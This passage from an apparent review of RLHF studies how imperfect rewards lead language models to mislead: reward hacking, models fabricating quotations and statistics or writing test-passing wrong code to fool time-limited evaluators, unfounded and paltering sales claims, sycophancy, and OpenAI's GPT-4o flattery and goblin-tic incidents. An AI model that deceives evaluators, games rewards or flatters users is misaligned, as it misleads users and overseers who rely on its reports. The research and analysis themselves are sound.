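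Optimizing an imperfect reward doesn't always make quality peak and then decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simple example of a proxy that is always wrong by the same amount. Such a proxy ranks answers exactly as true quality does, so best-of-N can't do systematic harm. The paper also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which quality may improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

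Overall quality can keep rising while one fault gets worse. *CriticHack* (2026) reports this in simulated robots, whose task success increased along with a specific kind of failure. Both measurements came directly from the simulator, so a judge's mistakes can't explain the result. Sycophancy could likewise grow unnoticed if a developer tracked only an average score.

How well a KL penalty can protect quality depends on how common very large errors are in the reward model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit if quality has no upper bound, the errors are independent of quality, and very large errors are sufficiently rare. If very large errors are more common, some policies earn an enormous reward with almost no divergence from the starting model and no gain in quality. For example, suppose the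 starting model gives a useless answer once in a million replies, and the reward model mistakenly gives that answer a reward of 10,000. A policy that gives the answer once in every thousand replies raises the average reward by about 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.006.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores consistent with the safer case. They don't think this explains why RLHF works, because the proof also requires errors to be independent of quality, which real errors probably aren't. For instance, a reward model that overrates confident mistakes makes its largest errors on some of the worst answers.

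### Why an accurate reward model can still produce a bad policy

A reward model can rank almost every pair of answers in a test correctly and still train a model to behave badly. Suppose one answer in a thousand is harmful but scores 10 points more than the rest, and the reward model ranks all the others perfectly. Only 0.2% of random pairs include a harmful answer, so the reward model is 99.8% accurate on a test of such pairs. Yet even a push of β = 1 multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which raises the share of harmful answers from 0.1% to 96%.

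The test measures average error over the audit distribution, but training produces a different set of answers, the policy-induced distribution. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves a bound that separates the reward model's error on data like its training set from a factor that can magnify that error, and which grows as the policy moves away from that data. In the example, training makes the harmful answers about 960 times as common, so a mistake that hardly affected the test result comes to dominate the model's behaviour.

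More data of the same kind may not fix this. If the reward model is too simple to represent human preferences exactly, its best approximation depends on which answers are common. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that, even with unlimited comparisons, a reward model that fits the starting model's answers as well as possible can be wrong about the trained model's answers.

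Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the outcome of training. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels and used each in turn as the gold standard for the others. For each pair of gold standard and proxy, they compared a policy trained on the proxy with one trained on the gold standard. The rank correlation between the proxy's accuracy and the policy's success was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy therefore helps predict the outcome, but reward models with similar accuracy produced policies of quite different quality.

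Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing a reward model on answers from the same language model that it will train. The quality of the test answers mattered more. For PPO, accuracy predicted success better when the test compared very good answers with middling ones. This fits the theory, since strong optimisation depends on how the reward model ranks answers near the top.

This fits Malik and colleagues' finding that RewardBench 2 scores were weakly related to the results of PPO. Among eight strong reward models that shared a base model with the policy being trained, the one with the lowest benchmark score produced the best policy, though only 1.2 points separated the best policy from the worst.

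Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy can improve extremely slowly under a perfectly accurate reward model if the reward model gives nearly equal scores to all the answers the policy is likely to produce. As the variance of those scores shrinks, the minimum training time grows in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3. A less accurate reward model that separates the answers more widely can therefore produce more real improvement in the same time. It can also amplify its biases faster, because a wider gap has the same effect as a larger β.

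Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained language models to imitate a gold-standard judge. Some scored answers directly, and others reasoned first. After this training, the two kinds differed much less than before in how well they matched the gold standard on a fixed test, but the policies trained with them differed sharply. Policies trained with the direct judges followed Gao's pattern, with rising rewards and a falling gold score. Policies trained with the reasoning judges earned very high gold scores, but by producing answers that fooled the gold-standard judge as well. Liu and colleagues discovered this only by reading the answers.

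## Does RLHF make answers more correct or only more convincing?

RLHF can make answers more correct when the reward tracks correctness, and only more convincing when it doesn't. In Leng and colleagues' experiments, PPO raised a model's accuracy on school maths problems by 19 points. In other experiments, people approved of a model's answers more often after RLHF, although the answers were right about as often as before. These experiments compare a model before and after training, so they are better evidence of RLHF's effects than tests of finished assistants. But each tests a whole training set-up, including a particular reward and the information available to the model.

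### Evaluators with a time limit

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) chose two tasks whose answers they could check. (A different Wen and colleagues studied the accuracy of reward models.) In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the automatic tests, 34 on average.

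The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for each task and then trained it further with PPO. For the questions, they tried two reward models, a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and a task-specific one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated evaluators in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward correlated with evaluators' judgements at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two evaluators (0.63).

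The researchers then hired 35 freelancers to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The freelancers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. None of them knew which version of the model they were judging, and they earned more for correct judgements.

| | Questions, general reward model | Questions, task-specific reward model | Programming |
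|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval (points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last row covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in correctness can't explain the increase. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

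Carelessness doesn't explain the result. The freelancers used their full three minutes on both versions, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, so a few gullible people didn't cause the result either. However, the programming result comes from only ten people, and its p-value of 0.049 is just below the usual threshold for statistical significance.

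### How the trained models misled people

The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but its inventions were more persuasive afterwards. On a question about the effects of redirecting funds to open-access journals, both versions chose the wrong answer. The original model gave a vague argument about publishers' income, while the RLHF-trained model made up quotations full of economic statistics. An evaluator accepted the RLHF-trained model's answer because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

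The trained model also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. Its arguments were more consistent than those of the earlier version, which sometimes revealed its error by starting with a defense of one answer and ending with a defense of the other.

The programming model learned to write wrong programs that passed the tests people were likely to try. In one case, its program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, and had fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first. It is unsurprising that the model learned to pass simple tests, since it was rewarded for doing so. The change in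 style is more interesting because readability did not affect the reward.

Training can make invented statistics more common without any intention to deceive. This happens when they raise the reward and the reward does not depend on whether they are real.

Wen and colleagues also ran a control that rewarded only correct answers to questions and programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell, and acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than in the main experiment. The question-answering model's explanations remained unconvincing, so evaluators often said they were unsure. For programs, evaluators' confidence became a better guide to correctness. The control used a subset of 160 questions, but it is good evidence that the models learned to persuade because of the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

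The team tried to catch the errors with a classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In another model, the classifier had separated good programs from deliberately sabotaged ones almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on the wrong programs from the team's own model.

### The dispute over the missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that flaws in the experiment's set-up may have produced much of the reported effect. Their reproduced model gave the same letter, A or B, in about 98% of its answers. The published model answered B 88.5% of the time even before reinforcement learning.

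The model might have been guessing because, according to the code, it received only the first 480 or so tokens of each story during training, and the stories average about 5,000. GPT-4o classified 88.6% of the shortened training stories as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, not the story. If a model can't find the right answer and its reward doesn't depend on finding it, it can learn little from training except how to sound right.

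Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and asked the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original model's had stayed at about 50%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

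Wen and colleagues replied in the forum version of the critique that the flaws in the reward were part of the design, because real raters with little time can't check a long article either. They added that some widely used training software cuts off long inputs, and that companies with less computing power may still face this problem. They had not prompted or trained the models to deceive, and they stood by their claim that the deception was unintended.

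The reply is a better defence of the reward models than of the shortened stories. Many raters do judge answers without checking the source, but an assistant answering questions about a document has normally been given the whole document. Wen's finding that accuracy on the questions didn't improve is therefore weak evidence about RLHF in general. The control is a partial answer to this criticism, because accuracy did rise there, presumably with the same shortened stories, once the reward depended on accuracy.

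Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so they didn't measure the effect on people. They considered the problem fixed when accuracy stopped falling, but a model could still become more persuasive while its accuracy stayed flat. They also tested only one of the three set-ups. In the programming task, the training software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. The critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

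The experiment is therefore good evidence about cases where the model can't work out the answer and the reward can't detect a bluff. Such cases occur in deployment when users ask for information a model has no access to. But the experiment doesn't show how large the effect is in a well-run training pipeline. Chandna and colleagues think the published effect sizes are probably much too large, though they don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

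### When the model has the facts

If a model has been told something and still makes a false claim about it, a missing document can't be the reason. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this case in a simulated shop. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true.

In each of the 3,600 scenarios, a customer wanted a product with a certain feature. An assistant had private information about the cheapest of three products, which showed that it had the feature, showed that it didn't, or left the question open. The researchers compared Llama-3-8b before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction, using another language model to classify what the assistant told the customer.

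| What the assistant had been told | Said the product had the feature, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

RLHF multiplied the odds of an unfounded positive claim about a product by about 21 when the relevant information was missing and by about 16 when the information contradicted the claim. Averaged over these two conditions and a third, in which the product had the feature, the share of accurate statements fell from 71% to 44%. But a test that included only products with the feature would have shown a 10-point improvement.

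Liang and colleagues also asked whether the model had lost track of the truth or merely stopped reporting it. They put each claim to the model as a multiple-choice question and took the probability it gave to "true" as its internal belief, $p$. They then compared this with what it told the customer, $y$, which is 1 for a positive claim and 0 for a negative one. Their "Bullshit Index" is

$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |\mathrm{corr}(p, y)|.$$

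An index near 1 means the model's claims have almost nothing to do with its beliefs, while an index near 0 means they follow its beliefs closely or, as with a consistent liar, reverse them. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.216 to 0.355. The researchers conclude that the model became "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than it became confused about it.

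Some of this rise may come from a lower standard for making claims, which also misleads customers but isn't quite the same as indifference to the truth. Suppose a model's beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it makes a positive claim whenever its belief is above 0.5, its index is 0.13. If it lowers that threshold to 0.1, the index rises to 0.48, although its beliefs still fully determine its claims. The published results fit this possibility, since positive claims increased especially sharply where belief was low.

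RLHF also changed how the assistant misled people. In the shop scenarios, paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression, rose by 57.8 points. For example, an assistant might praise an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its high risk. Unverified claims rose by 55.6 points. Meanwhile, more than 80% of answers received the highest satisfaction rating. Paltering also became more harmful. Holding the other tactics constant, it lowered the value of customers' choices by 0.49 on the study's scale before RLHF and by 0.89 afterwards.

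These counts of tactics are less reliable than the results on false claims because they depend on a language model's judgement, and people barely agreed with each other on which answers contained each tactic (0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The increases were also much smaller outside the shop, at 8 to 10 points in scenarios covering 100 kinds of assistant and 4 to 10 points on political questions.

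The reward in this study is an extreme case because it was based on the user's immediate satisfaction. A customer who is falsely told that the cheapest product has everything they want may be pleased with the answer and only discover the problem when the product arrives. Commercial developers combine approval with other signals, so the experiment shows what can happen when a model is trained on approval alone.

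### Calibration before and after training

RLHF can also change the probabilities a model gives its possible answers. The best-known example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). According to Calibration Ledger's *GPT-4 (OpenAI)*, OpenAI found that the pretrained model's probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after RLHF.

These probabilities differ from the confidence ratings that Leng and colleagues studied, which the model writes in its answer. Most users never see the probabilities, and how sure an assistant sounds doesn't show whether they are well calibrated.

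RLHF makes a model less calibrated because its training objective differs from that of pretraining. Next-token prediction penalises a model least when its probabilities match the true frequencies. RLHF rewards high scores, which favours concentrating probability on whichever answer scores best. Suppose a pretrained model gives one option 70% and another 30%, and the likelier option is right in 70% of such cases. If the reward model scores the likelier option one point higher, training at β = 3 raises its probability to 98%. That option is still right only 70% of the time, so the model is now overconfident.

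More recent measurements fit this explanation. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The pretrained and supervised fine-tuned versions were better calibrated, while the version that also had direct preference optimisation was significantly miscalibrated. Since supervised fine-tuning also uses next-token prediction, this suggests that the preference objective causes the miscalibration, rather than assistant training in general. However, the comparison covers only one model family, and direct preference optimisation isn't the PPO procedure used in early RLHF.

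*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports calibration errors of 21.2% for GPT-4o and 25.2% for a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained with supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. These figures alone don't show that training caused the errors. But using a pretrained model's confidence to adjust that of the finished model reduced the errors to 7.0% and 5.4%, so pretrained models contain useful information about uncertainty that the finished models' own probabilities don't reflect.

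### Was sycophancy there before RLHF?

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) reports that models flatter users even before RLHF, which would mean that RLHF isn't the origin of the behaviour. In one test, a user introduces herself as Alice, a language researcher, says that her field is making good progress, and asks whether the model agrees that most of the field's research is on the wrong track. Larger models agreed with the user's view much more often, even with no RLHF, and the amount of RLHF made little difference.

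Perez and colleagues suggested that pretrained models learn this behavior from internet discussions between people with similar views. Many of their test questions are matters of opinion, so the test measures more than agreement with mistakes. When a pretrained model produces an agreeable reply, that may simply be a reasonable prediction of how such a conversation would continue.

In *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2023) ran the same research-opinion test on OpenAI's models and got a different result. The pretrained model davinci agreed with the user 53.7% of the time and the newer davinci-002 53.5%, where 50% would mean no tendency to agree. Larger models were no more sycophantic than smaller ones. A commenter with access to the pretrained GPT-4 reported 56.7%.

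Readers proposed several explanations for the conflict, and nostalgebraist tested two of them. The first was that Perez's team had counted how often the agreeable answer was more likely, instead of averaging its probability, but switching to their measure hardly changed the results. The second was a difference in prompts, but matching theirs more closely moved davinci only to 56.7% and davinci-002 to 52.6%. Another reader wondered whether Anthropic's "no RLHF" models had already been trained on examples of polite dialogue, but the paper's description suggests that they had not. Differences in pretraining data remain a plausible but untested explanation.

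OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were both clearly sycophantic, but only text-davinci-003 had gone through reinforcement learning. OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning, partly on answers that labellers had given the top score. Human approval can therefore shape a model through the choice of training examples as well as through a reward, and comparing models "with and without RLHF" misses the effect of choosing examples.

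It is hard to tell from newer pretrained models whether RLHF causes sycophancy, because web text since 2023 contains many conversations with ChatGPT and similar assistants. A model trained on this text can learn to imitate a flattering chatbot before it receives any human feedback. If RLHF made those earlier assistants more sycophantic, its influence would show up even in a model with no RLHF steps. The models in the dispute between Perez and nostalgebraist largely predate this problem.

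The claim that RLHF "causes" sycophancy can mean that it creates the behaviour, amplifies it or fails to remove it. The evidence that it creates the behaviour is weak. In theory, training against a reward only reweights answers that the model could already give. Before RLHF, the shop assistant already made some false claims and Wen's model already invented evidence. OpenAI's models come closest to an exception, but one of the two sycophantic ones was trained without reinforcement learning.

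Amplification has better support. In the shop experiment, rewarding satisfaction produced a very large increase, and Shapira's theorems explain how such an increase can grow from a small bias. But amplification isn't universal. Sharma and colleagues got mixed results for Claude 2, and Ulurmak and Kurban conclude from their survey that sycophancy varies with the task, the preference data and the training set-up.

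The evidence that RLHF often fails to remove sycophancy is even stronger, because it doesn't depend on where the sycophancy came from. Claude 2 was sycophantic both before and after reinforcement learning, and Perez's models kept agreeing with users however much RLHF they received. A reward that strongly penalised unwarranted agreement should have reduced it in both cases. Leaving out RLHF would not have solved the problem, since these models were already sycophantic without it.

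## How did faulty updates pass the checks before release?

OpenAI has published accounts of two faults that reached ChatGPT's users despite testing before release. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, then the default model, flatter people and encourage rash decisions. From late 2025, several newer models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures. Neither fault lowered test scores. Users who tried the GPT-4o update before its release liked it, so the flattery may even have helped it pass the checks. The habit of mentioning creatures didn't affect the qualities OpenAI was scoring.

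### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was praising them absurdly. When one of them mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). Their New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

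By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's message. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

The rollback removed the worst version, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version it restored, released in late March and known internally as GG, was sycophantic too. OpenAI described GG as more balanced and kept it because going back further would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. He had already received puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

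### What each check showed

OpenAI usually tests many small changes to a model separately, combines them, and evaluates the result. The table lists the checks on the April update. The details on safety scores and return visits come from the newspaper's account, and the rest come from the company's. An A/B test compares how some users respond to the new version with how others respond to the old one.

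| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed prompts | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly misuse by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the highest-scoring candidates |
| A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side choices, patterns of use | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |
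| Hands-on testing by experts | Tone, helpfulness, fit with the company's rules | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Release test for sycophancy | None existed | No result |

OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, but none of that work had become part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. OpenAI did have tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch.

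The two accounts differ on how clearly the expert testers identified the fault. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the newspaper that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team's discussion never became a formal finding. But if the newspaper's account is right, OpenAI overruled people who had correctly identified the problem, which is a more serious failure than disregarding vague unease.

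OpenAI acknowledges that it had to choose between its testers' doubts and good results everywhere else, and that it chose wrongly. Willison called this the biggest mistake in the episode. The mistake is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless. If they often did, blocking every such update would have held back many harmless ones, and one more warning would have been weak evidence of a problem.

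### Why the A/B test couldn't catch the fault

An A/B test that measures user approval can reveal only faults that make users less satisfied. A model that wrongly tells people their business plans are excellent may please them more than one that points out the flaws, in which case the test records the fault as an improvement.

A larger test wouldn't help, because it would only make the developer more confident in the wrong decision. Suppose users prefer the flattering version in 55% of comparisons. With 100 comparisons, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the developer might dismiss the result as chance. With 10,000, it is half a point, and the flattering version is the clear winner.

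Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks also counted towards both the new training reward and the result of this A/B test. Ziegler and colleagues had warned about this kind of overlap. Unlike Meta with Llama 4 Maverick, OpenAI released the same version that users had voted on, so a switch of models can't explain the result.

Users liked the model in testing and complained about it days later, but the two groups may have had the same tastes. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's initial statement, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If one user in a thousand disliked the flattery enough to complain, a test on 10,000 people would include ten of them, and a full release would reach half a million. Their objections would barely change an average but could still be prominent on social media. Some people may also enjoy flattery at first and tire of it later. The initial statement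 supports this explanation, since it attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

### The suspected causes

OpenAI's fuller account lists several changes in the update, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's "early assessment", published four days after the rollback began, was that together they may have shifted the model towards sycophancy. It believes they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the new signal from users' clicks probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

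A simple example shows how changes that look safe separately can do harm together. Suppose the main reward puts a flattering answer 0.5 points below an honest one, and each of three changes raises the flattering answer's reward by 0.2. If the starting model flatters 30% of the time, the formula for ideal training at an optimisation strength of β = 10 gives these rates:

| Changes included | Reward for flattery relative to honesty | Flattering answers after training |
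|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | 0.3% |
| One | −0.3 | 2% |
| Two | −0.1 | 14% |
| All three | +0.1 | 54% |

With invented numbers, a developer who tested each change separately would see a rise from 0.3% to 2%, which is easy to miss, especially without a test for flattery. Memory and fresher data may also have had effects that a reward can't fully represent.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, teams inside OpenAI concluded that they had given too much weight to the exchanges that users liked. This agrees with the company's account but doesn't independently confirm it, since both come from people at OpenAI. A stronger test would be to retrain the model without the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and see whether the flattery disappeared, but OpenAI describes no such experiment. It is also unclear how new the use of clicks was. OpenAI initially described this feedback as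 a regular part of how it teaches its models, but in its fuller statement it called the reward an addition in this update. The company may have used clicks in some other way before.

OpenAI's account is better evidence of what the company did than of why the model changed. Outsiders couldn't otherwise have known which checks existed, and a company has little reason to invent an admission that it lacked an obvious test and overrode its own experts. But it has more reason to favour some explanations over others. OpenAI's post mentions "usage patterns" only briefly, as one of the A/B metrics, whereas the newspaper reports that the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure of success by April 2025. If OpenAI chose this version partly because of return visits, its commercial aims contributed to the failure, as well as a badly weighted reward.

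### Where the goblins came from

In its initial statement on sycophancy, OpenAI also said users would be able to choose from several default personalities. Training for one of them, "Nerdy", led to the goblins. Its system prompt asked for a mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language".

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to at least November 2025, just after GPT-5.1 came out. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few answers asked the team to include those words. "Goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers since the launch and "gremlin" 52% more common, but neither was frequent enough to seem alarming.

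The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where the words were appearing. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Per response, that is about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT:

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78.$$

A prompt that asks for playful language could produce more goblins without any special training, so the concentration alone doesn't show that the reward caused them. OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

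Like most audits of reward models, this comparison shows how often the reward was higher for answers with creatures, but not how much higher. The answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, but training would have made goblins more common in either case.

### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet goblins appeared in other answers too. OpenAI measured how often the words occurred during training with and without the prompt, and found that both rates grew by nearly the same proportion. For example, if 10% of Nerdy answers and 0.1% of other answers mention a goblin, doubling both rates gives 20% and 0.2%. Goblins are still far more common in Nerdy answers, but they also appear more often for people who never chose that personality.

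The habit can then become more persistent if developers use some of the model's answers from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If the reward has made goblins more common in those answers, the next model learns to mention them too, even if goblins are no longer rewarded. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

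OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often afterwards. The company also removed the reward that favoured them and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy setting, yet it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did without that setting. This is good evidence that the habit no longer depended on the prompt. It doesn't show how much of the habit came from reused data and how much from other training, and OpenAI reports no experiment that removed only one of them.

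### Why no test score revealed the goblins

A model can use goblin metaphors and still get calculations right and write working programs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model, gives results for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions), health advice, factual errors and deception, among other things. A model could mention goblins in every answer without losing points on most of these tests. OpenAI also replays real conversations with a new model before release, but it has the results labelled for problems such as harassment, and stray mentions of goblins aren't among them.

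Testers who read a sample of answers can also easily miss a rare word. If a word appears in one answer out of 10,000, a 175% increase raises that to 2.75 in 10,000. A tester who reads 300 answers then has about an 8% chance of seeing the word at all, and a single appearance wouldn't look like a habit. A program could count the word across millions of answers, but someone would first have to suspect that word.

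People noticed the habit only once it was frequent enough to encounter repeatedly. When OpenAI began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, employees saw the goblins immediately, and the company added an instruction to suppress them. It also published a command that starts Codex without that instruction, which shows that the prompt hides the tendency rather than removing it. The company's system-prompt change in April 2025 had a similar limitation. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes system prompts as easy to modify but less effective than changes in training.

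### Flattery and goblins compared

| | GPT-4o update | Creature metaphors |
|---|---|---|
| What the reward favoured | Answers users liked, which could include agreeable ones | Playful answers, especially with creature words |
| Who noticed | Some expert testers before release, then many users | Users, a safety researcher and other employees |
| How long it lasted | About five days, though the restored version was also sycophantic | At least five months, across several models |
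| Main response | Rollback, then training against sycophancy in GPT-5 | Removed the reward and filtered the data |

The goblins were less harmful than the flattery but lasted longer, probably in part because nobody had an urgent reason to trace them. OpenAI's explanation of them is better supported, though. It compared answers to the same tasks, tracked the words through training and found them in the data for a later model. Its assessment of the flattery was published within days and included no comparable measurements.

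Mentions of goblins are also far easier to trace than flattery. A program can search for the word "goblin", but identifying flattery requires knowing whether the praise is deserved. "This is an excellent plan" may be accurate for one user and dangerous for another. A similar investigation of sycophancy would therefore first need a reliable way to identify it.

### What OpenAI changed

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its A/B tests and let some volunteers try models early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and to treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch. It said it would block launches based on imperfect measurements or expert judgement, even when A/B results looked good.

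The clearest evidence that OpenAI kept a promise came with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy on conversations resembling real use and used that score as a training reward. On a fixed set of prompts, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main, the fast version of GPT-5, a drop of 64%. In a random sample of real answers from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common in answers to free users and 75% less common in answers to paying users. Measuring sycophancy itself removes the main weakness of the April test, because a fault can now count against a model even if users like it.

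These results also depend on how OpenAI defines and detects sycophancy. A model trained to lower a sycophancy score might learn to flatter in ways the score misses. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, raises this worry but accepts that subtler flattery would be a large improvement in the short term. The fall in sycophancy in real traffic is evidence that the training worked beyond the fixed prompts, but it can't rule out flattery that the graders don't recognise.

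In April 2025, emotional reliance was a research topic but not part of the release process. It has since become a regular test. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced new test sets for it with an update of 3 October 2025, and the company was still reporting results a year later. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the new model did better than its predecessor in simulated conversations about emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm. Emotional reliance overlaps only partly with sycophancy, since a model can praise a student's bad essay without encouraging the student to depend on the model.

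OpenAI has also announced later updates to its default model more openly. It introduced one in *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) and described a further revision in release notes. *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* quotes a remark that the revised model improved on "Sycophancy, factuality, and multilingual performance". Users can learn from such a remark that something changed, but it can't replace a published score. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the default models released that August, has no section on sycophancy, though the company may still test for it internally.

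The same card gives some idea of how OpenAI now handles conflicting results. In deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of the new model's messages that broke policy rose from 3.3% to 9.9%, a statistically significant increase. OpenAI released the model anyway, because tests with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

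In both this decision and the one in April 2025, a good result from users outweighed a warning from another test. But the 2026 online test looked for bad answers instead of relying on approval, so its result was more relevant to the warning. It could still have missed rare cases. OpenAI doesn't say in the card how many conversations about self-harm the online test included, so a reader can't tell how much reassurance it offers.

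In September 2026 OpenAI went further in guarding against harmful cyber actions. As part of those protections, its *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from use inside the company. This doesn't show that flattery could stop a launch. System cards can't settle that either, because OpenAI publishes them for the models it releases, and a model it held back over its personality would probably never have one.

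## Which conditions of real use bring out faults that tests miss?

Models tend to make more mistakes or agree more readily when users are sad, when the assistant has information about who they are, and when they ask for advice about their own behaviour. Very long conversations also make some faults more common. Most standard tests include none of these conditions. Researchers have usually studied them by keeping a question fixed and changing the text around it, and the effects range from almost nothing in some models to tens of percentage points in others.

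### Warm models and sad users

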